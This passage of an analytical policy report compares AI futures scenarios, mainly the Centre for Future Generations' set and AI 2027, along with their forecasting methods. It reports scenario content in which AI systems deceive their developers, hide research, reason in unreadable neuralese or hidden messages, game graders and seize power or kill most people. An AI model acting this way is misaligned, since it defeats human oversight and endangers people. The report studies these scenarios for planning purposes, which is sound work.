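This is unconvincing because governments react not only to what AI can already do, but also to what they expect it to do and what they think a rival expects. In Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race scenario, the American president starts a secret project in the second half of 2026, after a model finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. AI doesn't dramatically speed up research until late 2027. The scenario still fits the rule, because both factors are true by the end, but hacking ability starts the race about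 a year before automated research could.

The rule excludes a future in which the United States and China commit to a race and AI then falls short of expectations. In that future, Europe could face chip restrictions and pressure to choose a side without getting the powerful AI that was supposed to justify them. The Plateau story does not cover this case, because its arms race rhetoric has largely faded by late 2026.

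### Open models without a disaster

The Centre left out the case in which powerful open models do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more useful for planning and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. It does not claim that such models must lead to large-scale misuse. Dropping this rule alone would raise the number of survivors from 210 to 280.

The published coding contradicts the staff's explanation. It lists the discarded pair as powerful open models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case the staff said they wanted to keep. The count is the same whichever pair is discarded. A bigger problem is that the guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, so none of the nine factors records whether people misuse open models.

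Leaving out the harmless case can bias a policy test. If officials are considering a ban on powerful open models, and every future that contains such models also contains a serious attack, the ban always appears to prevent harm. Officials also need to test the ban against a future in which defences hold and it mainly stops hospitals from running a capable model on their own computers.

Some of this future reappeared in the stories the staff wrote. In A Bright Winter, one of the Plateau endings, open models are cheap and useful, although many are small or out of date. In the website version of The Agent Economy, from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, people can switch from American platforms to slightly weaker open alternatives.

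### Ten endings and two versions of Big AI

The staff grouped the remaining combinations by asking whether changing one factor would alter the decision facing a policymaker. If not, they merged the variation into another scenario. They also expected readers to be able to handle at most about ten scenarios.

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: data run short and general agents stay unreliable | A Bright Winter: AI becomes an ordinary, affordable tool | Decentralised Mayhem: hackers use an open model whose safeguards someone has removed |
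| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | The Agent Economy: AI agents do much of the office work | Silicon Blackmail: companies threaten to withdraw services from governments that regulate them |
| Diplomacy: an AI escapes its developer's control and governments start to cooperate | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses advanced AI | Unstable Pause: cooperation gives way to rivalry |
| Arms Race: the United States and China build secret state projects | Hot War: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar World: a nuclear standoff leads to a fragile truce |
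| Take-off: AI takes over AI research | The Cognitive Revolution: people become richer but lose influence | Loss of Control: AI systems seize power |

The website arranges the five scenarios along two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Readers therefore see something much like the usual two-by-two matrix, even though the Centre used nine factors to avoid being limited to two.

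The Big AI scenario also differs between the website and the July 2025 document. In the document's version of Silicon Blackmail, the European Union weakens planned data rules after American companies threaten to leave. On the website, the European Commission refuses to give in and the companies begin pausing their services. Both versions are useful tests, but they require different preparations, and two officials discussing "Silicon Blackmail" may have opposite outcomes in mind.

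The Centre assigned no probabilities, yet it titled its press release *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*. The scenarios cannot support that claim about likelihood, because the Centre chose which futures to write. The Centre separately argues on its website that even today's AI could change work and culture if more people used it. That is reasonable, but it does not make a mild future impossible, and A Bright Winter comes close to describing one.

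### What the experts changed

The Centre borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts comment over several rounds and organisers revise the material in between. It shared drafts in September 2024 and held structured discussions in November. It asked whether the stories were plausible, what they missed and how they portrayed the main actors. It also asked narrower questions of specialists in fields such as biosecurity and Chinese AI.

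The Centre counts 20 experts but names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. It lists none of the other 15 as currently working for an EU institution or a national government, although the scenarios are meant for people who do.

The clearest change was to Arms Race. The staff had assumed that competition between state-backed projects would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long, divided standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. In Hot War, attacks destroy chip factories and data centres, so Europe most needs alternative supplies. In Multipolar World, Europe helps to monitor a truce and needs inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a military system.

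Other comments led the staff to say more about how AI would affect major economies. In early 2025, after the structured discussions, the staff also wrote a new ending for Take-off, with more developers in more countries, but this was in response to strong open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Centre reports no changes to the nine factors or the four rules. People who receive a finished draft find it easier to question an ending than the choices that produced the whole set.

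The reviewers also included Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Similarities between these groups' scenarios are therefore weak evidence that the groups reached the same conclusions independently. Kokotajlo has since moved his median date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported in early 2026.

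The Centre excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the review independent of commercial interests. This reduced the risk that AI companies would use the scenarios to argue for weaker regulation or larger subsidies, much as Shell used its scenarios to influence governments. But it also deprived the review of knowledge about unreleased systems. Two of the four rules depend on automated research, and AI companies hold the best evidence about it. Kokotajlo once worked at OpenAI, but inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

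By contrast, the Centre for International Governance Innovation's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop, held with the Canadian government, that included industry representatives. A middle course would be to let companies correct technical claims in writing and publish their comments, without giving them a say in which futures to keep.

### Putting numbers on the stories

The Centre estimated the size of the largest training run in each year of each story. It started from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for xAI's Grok 3, which it treated as the largest run of 2024. Each story has a starting growth factor, g, and a damping factor, d, which slows growth as electricity, chips and data become harder to obtain:

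| Scenario | Starting growth per year (g) | Damping (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The simplest reading is that the growth factor is g in the first year, g × d in the second, g × d² in the third, and so on. After n years, the largest run is

C = C₀ × gⁿ × d^(n(n−1)/2)

where C₀ is the 2024 figure. The exponent of d is the sum 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1). This gives the following results for the slowest and fastest stories, before the staff's adjustments for events such as wars:

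| Year | Plateau: growth | Plateau: largest run | Take-off: growth | Take-off: largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.50 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.50 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2026 | 1.75 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.15 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1.23 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.84 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 0.86 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.55 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.30 | 8.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 0.42 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.07 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

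In Plateau, the largest training run shrinks after 2027 and by 2030 is only slightly bigger than in 2024. That roughly fits A Bright Winter, in which companies stop training new large models in 2028. But the damping might instead apply only to the part of the growth factor above 1, so that runs never shrink. This small ambiguity in the method matters far more for Plateau than for Take-off. Under the second reading, Plateau would reach 1.1 × 10²⁸ in 2030, about 20 times as much as under the first, while Take-off would reach 2.9 × 10²⁹, less than twice as much.

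Training compute is higher in the narratives than in the formula on either reading. In Plateau, public models exceed 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, and a company then starts a training run five times as large as any of them. That run would use at least 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about twice the 2027 figure in the table. In Take-off, the leading models pass 10²⁹ by summer 2028, a level the formula does not reach until 2030, or 2029 if the damping applies only to growth above 1. Training compute grows more than fivefold a year in that narrative, while growth in the formula starts at 3.5-fold. A regulator estimating when models will cross a legal threshold could get dates more than a year apart from the same scenario.

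Every story also starts below the historical trend, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put at about fourfold a year. The fastest starting rate is close to the 3.4-fold that the Centre takes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that growth in the world's total AI computing power has fallen from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold a year and will reach 1.25-fold by 2031. The fall from 2.2 to 1.25 over five years works out to about 11% a year, close to Take-off's 10% and far from Plateau's 30%. But total computing power and the largest single run can grow at different rates, so the estimate supports damping in general more than any particular value.

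A separate projection tracks scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. The slower stories add 0.05 to 0.1 a year and the faster ones 0.2 to 0.25. Take-off's figure for 2025 is 1.21, the median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which implies a rise about twice the largest yearly step above. The Centre describes these numbers as illustrations, and they are best used to compare the stories.

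### The stories against 2025 and 2026

Of the five scenarios, Plateau has matched events least well. In it, progress levels off by late 2026 and investors become reluctant to pay for larger models. But METR's time horizon showed no slowdown by November 2026. Global AI computing power was growing more slowly but still more than doubling each year, and Europe 2031 attributes the slower growth mainly to bottlenecks in chip manufacturing, not to a shortage of investment.

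Yet Plateau describes one limit well. Its companies train models on tasks that software can grade, but the models learn to trick the grader, and the gains do not spread easily to other work. This fits METR's and Epoch AI's findings on judgement. Take-off instead assumes that models learn less clear-cut work, such as writing, by rating each other's answers against written criteria. Evidence on whether this works would help a regulator choose between the two scenarios more than another measurement of progress on gradable tasks would.

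Of the five scenarios, Take-off has matched AI capabilities best so far. Özcan and colleagues placed a major leap in AI software engineering in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large step up on METR's chart. In their scenario, AI also speeds up overall innovation 1.5-fold by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project later inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

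This match is not unique to Take-off, because Big AI also has a 50% speed-up by early 2026. Several stories share some of their opening until an event separates them. Take-off and Big AI diverge in 2027, when research at Take-off's leading companies triples in pace while Big AI's companies focus on selling products.

The scenarios match actual adoption less well. Big AI describes AI as indispensable by 2026, but only about one in four British firms was using it that year. The Centre had treated rapid adoption as a consequence mainly of capability and competition, so none of its scenarios combined powerful AI with slow adoption. GO-Science's second set also lacks that combination.

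Arms Race is the hardest story to check, because its American project begins in secret in 2026 and only about 200 people know of it. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing similar has happened. But the story includes visible signs that a regulator could monitor, such as prominent researchers going silent on social media, vast new construction sites and a drop in model releases.

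### From five futures to twenty policies

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, tests more than 40 policy options against the five scenarios and recommends 20. Evaluators scored each option's urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and each evaluator chose a top ten. According to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, which contains the project's reports to a funder, the team also briefed officials from the European Commission and national governments and used their questions to update the scenarios.

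One recommendation is to unify Europe's capital markets so that AI companies can raise money more easily. The evaluators considered this critical in Big AI and Arms Race, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. It is a robust decision in the sense that Europe would benefit from it in every scenario. But half of the 20 options are not specific to AI, and many would be worth considering without the scenarios.

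The published test also uses the five scenarios rather than their ten endings. A policy on open models might help in A Bright Winter and do serious damage in Decentralised Mayhem, but both are endings of the Plateau scenario. The Centre recommends research to make open models harder to misuse, which would help in either ending. A regulator who must decide whether to allow a particular release before that research succeeds still needs to judge which ending is more likely.

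## AI 2027 and scenarios built on a breakthrough

In a breakthrough scenario, progress departs from the trend because a specific technical advance removes a limit built into the trend. The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by December 2027. Unlike the OECD's "accelerates" trajectory, which assumed faster progress, *AI 2027* describes the inventions that cause it.

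### How a small team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned it into a story. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. By Kokotajlo's account, it also got many things wrong. One author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared, according to the blog Second Thoughts.

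The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario's first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). They also ran about 25 role-play exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

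This consultation shaped the scenario's details but did not determine which future it described. The team also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Their median was 2033, while in the story it happens in March 2027. A scenario built around their median would have had to extend into the 2030s to include this milestone.

AI 2027 uses 2027 because its authors considered it the single most likely year, although their median estimates were later. In a hypothetical example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the best single guess, but the event will probably come later.

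### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a series of OpenBrain models. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, and China steals it the following month. By March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research.

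Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define the milestones behind this chain:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all research tasks, including choosing what to study | August 2027 |
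| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

Coding comes first because a program can check whether code works, while nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good. AI 2027 calls the ability to judge research ideas "research taste". It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have enough research taste to be a superhuman researcher, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would need new science, not just more engineering.

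### The advances the story supposes

In AI 2027, Agent-2 never finishes training. Its developers update it every day on data that the previous day's version produced, which removes the usual separation between a training period and a finished product.

In March 2027, OpenBrain adds what AI 2027 calls neuralese. Current models reason at length by writing text and reading it back. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while a model's internal state holds thousands of numbers. Neuralese feeds that state directly back into the model, which could transmit over 1,000 times as much information per step. But people can no longer read the model's reasoning and must ask it to summarise its thoughts. Meta researchers tested the idea in 2024, but AI 2027 says that, as far as its authors know, no leading company had put it into its best models,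 because it makes training less efficient. The scenario assumes that better techniques change this by April 2027.

The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. A developer first uses far more computing power than usual to get better answers from a model, for example by running many copies and keeping the best results. It then trains a new model to produce similar answers with less computing power, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go this way. The method works well where a program can check the answers, and in the scenario, models can also judge less clear-cut work by 2027. METR's and Epoch AI's results from November 2026 make this the least secure of the three assumptions, though METR found that judgement was improving.

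AI 2027 suggests that if neuralese fails, models might instead learn to reason in an efficient artificial language or to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. But it says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in honest English, people would notice dangerous goals far more easily, and the story would be much more optimistic.

### Fitting a century of research into a year

AI 2027 measures AI's effect on research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall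 progress only about fivefold.

Faster coding speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding, because experiments still take time to run. If coding takes up half of research time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of its former time, so it doesn't quite double in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess for the multiplier of a superhuman coder is 5, which includes other gains, such as more flexibility in choosing which projects to run.

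To date each milestone, they estimated how long humans alone would need to get there with fixed computing power, and then divided by the multiplier, which rises along the way. If humans would need H years, and the multiplier grows by a constant ratio from m₁ to m₂ as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

T = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This simplified version comes close to their simulation:

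| Step | Human-only time, with 80% range | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 → 25 | 4.8 months |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 → 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 → 2,000 | 1.9 months |

On the central estimates, the steps add up to 118 years of human research in about ten months, but the uncertainty is enormous. At the top of its range, the middle step takes six years instead of four months, and the last takes nearly 1,700 years. The ten-month total also depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If a shortage of computing power for experiments held it at 25, the last two steps would take more than four and a half years.

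### One vote, two endings

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect by September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them. It has learned to value succeeding at tasks more than honesty, because training rewarded it for looking honest when nobody could check whether it was. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while the leading Chinese project is two months behind.

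In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build robot factories and weapons, then negotiate a peace treaty that benefits only the AIs. In mid-2030, their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Outside experts join the project and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president uses emergency powers to give the company its American rivals' computing power. Humans keep control of AI, but only a very small group holds that control.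 This ending was written second, to describe a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, and *AI 2027* does not recommend it as a plan.

AI 2027 illustrates a gap in any rule that applies at release, and regulators can learn from it even if they doubt the scenario's dates or expect no speedup in AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders. It uses Agent-3 only internally for months, so the British know nothing about it.

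### A procedure for breakthrough scenarios

None of the teams behind such scenarios has published a general method, so the steps below are reconstructed from AI 2027, GO-Science's Unpredictable Advanced AI and the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off.

1. Name a limit that the baseline assumes. In AI 2027, models must reason through text. In GO-Science's story, only companies with vast numbers of chips can build the best systems.
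2. Suppose a specific advance that removes the limit, and check that someone has at least tried it on a small scale. Neuralese passes because of Meta's experiments.
3. Date the advance, and give the reason for the date. AI 2027 dates neuralese by when its benefits would outweigh its training costs.
4. Trace the effects through an explicit model, so that readers can change one assumption and see what follows.
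5. List early signs that the advance is coming, and signs that it is not.

The fourth step also lets other people write variants. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes two premises of AI 2027: OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind, and shutting down Agent-4 goes less smoothly than in the slowdown ending. The first change alone gives OpenBrain more to lose from a pause, because a rival would overtake it within weeks.

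### An example: learning after deployment

Suppose that in December 2026 a regulator applies these steps to the limit that Agent-2 removes. Companies usually freeze a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) before releasing it. A copy that works in a hospital can keep notes, but the work does not change its weights.

The assumed advance is a method for updating the weights from each day's work without damaging older skills, and for combining what many copies have learned. AI 2027 put this in January 2027. The regulator might also test early 2028, since dates from AI companies tend to be somewhat early. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the progress company leaders predicted six months ahead would typically have taken six to 18 months, while most other forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress.

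If 10,000 copies each work eight hours a day (again, invented figures), they collect 80,000 hours of experience daily, or 40 working years. The company with the most customers therefore learns fastest and pulls ahead. A customer that changes supplier loses everything its system has learned about the business. AI would also become better at ordinary jobs, where familiarity with a workplace matters.

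The effect on safety testing is more serious. Suppose each daily update has a one in 1,000 chance of weakening a safeguard without anyone noticing. The chance that this has happened at least once after n days is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9% after three months and 31% after a year. A safety certificate issued at release would become less reliable every week. The regulator would need to test the system while it is in use, or require the company to keep old versions so it can undo a bad update.

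Early signs would include contracts that specify who owns what a model learns at a customer's site, products without version numbers, and tests in which a model improves over several weeks even after someone deletes its notes. A contrary sign would be that longer notes work almost as well as changing the weights. Customers would then get much of the benefit while the tested model stayed the same, so testing rules would need less revision.

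### How often technologies jump ahead

For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for historical precedents in 38 technological trends. It projected each trend forward from its past and measured how many years early each new record came. An advance at least ten years ahead of trend counted as a discontinuity, and one at least 100 years ahead counted as a large discontinuity. The group called a discontinuity robust if it broke a clear trend in the data.

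They found ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive thousands of years ahead of its trend. The others included the first transatlantic telegraph cables, a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far bigger than any before it. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, and about half contained a discontinuity of any size. But averaged over their long histories, each trend had a large jump only about once per thousand years.

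The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends where they suspected a jump. So a breakthrough is unlikely in any particular year, but over a long period it is a real possibility that planners can't rule out.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits slow trends better than fast ones. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or an increase of more than 100,000-fold. A single new model could be the most important event in a generation and still not count as a ten-year jump. AI 2027 does not strictly need such a jump, because its research speeds up through many successive steps. The historical study therefore provides a rate for sudden inventions like neuralese but little evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

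### The curve behind the date

The most technical criticism concerns how the team estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. One method in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on the kind of task METR uses, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, 45% that each would be 10% shorter than the last, and 10% that each would be 10% longer.

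The shrinking curve reaches infinity after 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever the starting point. To see how much this matters, suppose that AI in March 2025 could do only 15-second tasks:

| Horizon in March 2025 | Months to a ten-year horizon, constant doubling | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 41 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting with AI sixty times less capable delays the forecast arrival date by only four months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on data about current systems. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed the curve because recent doublings had been faster than older ones, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasons to expect some acceleration,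 but they don't support the 10% figure in particular.

The AI 2027 team changed its model in response to criticism. In May 2025 Lifland moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 under one method, and from 2028 to 2030 under a second, which added up the gaps between a benchmark and real work. The team later found a programming error in the second method. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the program could use a threefold AI speedup of research when the intended formula gave a multiplier of 1.87. The error made the median about nine months too early. The team also corrected a published graph whose curve had not come from the model.

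By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had switched to mainly tracking uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling took five months, and that full automation required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method depends much less on a speculative curve, but uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, 1.04, comes from a METR study and would move the date to 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

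### Precision, vividness and influence

AI 2027 gives its fictional company a revenue, a share of the world's computing power and an approval rating of −35%. Its authors argue that concrete claims expose gaps in their thinking and let others check who was right, and they have publicly graded their own predictions. But a precise number is useful only if evidence supports it. The authors say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and in December 2025 they added a warning that both supplements rely substantially on intuitive judgement. Nothing in the story's style shows where the evidence weakens, so the dates in 2027 look as firm as those in 2025.

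Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a likely one. If ten steps each have an 80% chance given the steps before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, described the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered plausible. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the team's central forecast. The team added a note to the website explaining that its median forecasts had been somewhat later, but only in November 2025, seven months after the scenario was published with "2027" in its title.

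A widely read scenario can also affect the events it describes. Officials who read about a race that China almost wins may conclude that America must go faster, and companies can use the same story to ask for less regulation. AI 2027 says it is ["emphatically"](AI 2027) not meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses the hope that the events never happen.

 Their two endings support this, since racing ends in extinction, but a reader can still take the arms race itself as given.

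Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), and nearly a million people visited its website. This shows that the scenario drew attention, but not that it changed any decision. The team has since moved from describing a scenario to advocating policy. In July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

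### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the main rival baseline, appeared in the same month as AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They do not deny that AI is important or will keep improving.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them, each of which has its own pace. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. AI faces similar delays, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A self-driving car company cannot learn about rare accidents from a benchmark, so it has to expand slowly on real roads.

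Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power. They expect AI to have only a limited advantage over trained people at tasks such as predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human resistance limit how well anyone can do them. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their working time supervising it through audits, monitoring and restricted access. They therefore recommend resilience, such as stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such attempts would concentrate power and fail badly if a single safeguard broke.

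The evidence since then supports each side on a different point. British firms have been slow to adopt AI, and models have done poorly on work that is hard to check, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AI research sped up faster than even the AI 2027 team had predicted in August.

The two accounts conflict most directly over what happens inside an AI company. OpenBrain does not have to wait for hospitals or insurers to adopt its models, because it uses them itself. Slow adoption elsewhere will not prevent a rapid acceleration if software research can advance quickly on computers the company already owns. But the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also apply inside the company if research needs long experiments and feedback from the outside world. METR's work at Anthropic is relevant to this question, but the redactions leave it open.

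The two teams disagree less about policy. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both agreed that companies should be more transparent, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret acceleration in research. A regulator can act on these points without choosing between the baselines.

### How the dates have moved

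The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had been the most cautious from the start, observed that the authors had drifted towards its position and then "snapped back" in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's date for an automated coder moved earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's.

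The largest change came in November 2026, when METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their separate calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the earliest date by keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, and the latest by extrapolating from what staff reported about their own productivity. Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and did not treat research taste as a separate skill.

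### Milestones met and missed

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that reality was about a month behind the story in September 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by scenario co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo, was less favourable, putting progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. By August 2026 they had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

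The average hides large differences between predictions. Second Thoughts pointed out that in the first grading, AI's measured effect on research was only 17% of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the overall figure. A reply on the same blog noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the story's prediction. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the early-2026 chapter on coding automation "very on-point", and the gap between American and Chinese models was close to the predicted six months. But China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, and Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story by mid-2026. The biggest error was about public attention. The story predicted that AI would become a more prominent political issue, but surveys did not show this.

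The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 story, but time horizons were far behind it. AI 2027 has AI completing tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. A 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to roughly eight to ten hours at 80%, so reaching even one working year at that reliability would take nearly eight more doublings, or more than two years at the current rate. Lifland and colleagues can reasonably reply that nobody knows what horizon full automation requires. Still, the speed-up came without the capability that their original model had treated as its main precondition.

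A regulator needs to know which observations should change a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) suggests two triggers for abandoning plans that assume slow progress: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's published time horizon is approaching the first trigger. Only the companies hold the records needed to check the second, so a government would first need the right to see them.

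## Generating scenarios by computer

*AI 2027* took a small team nearly a year to write and describes one chain of events with two endings. A computer can search thousands of combinations in seconds and may find futures that no participant had proposed. People still have to supply the factors, events or judgements, so the results depend on how well they choose them.

### Cross-impact balance

The morphological analysis behind the British scenarios discards only combinations whose values contradict each other. Many of those it keeps would not last, because some of their values would push others to change. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, looks for combinations that would last. Analysts list the possible states of each factor, then score how strongly each state favours or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from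 −3 to +3. The scores can come from published research, experts or the analysts' own estimates, according to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the rule. A combination is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l that the factor could take,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the combination, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of factor j. Each factor must be in the state that the other factors support most, or in one that ties for the most support.

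Suppose a regulator picks three factors, each with two possible states: AI progress is fast or slow, the best models are closed or open for anyone to download, and rules are strict or light. Each invented score below shows support for the state at the top of its column, and the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | on fast progress | on closed models | on strict rules |
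|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −1 |
| Closed models | +2 | – | −2 |
| Open models | −2 | – | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | +1 | – |
| Light rules | +1 | −1 | – |

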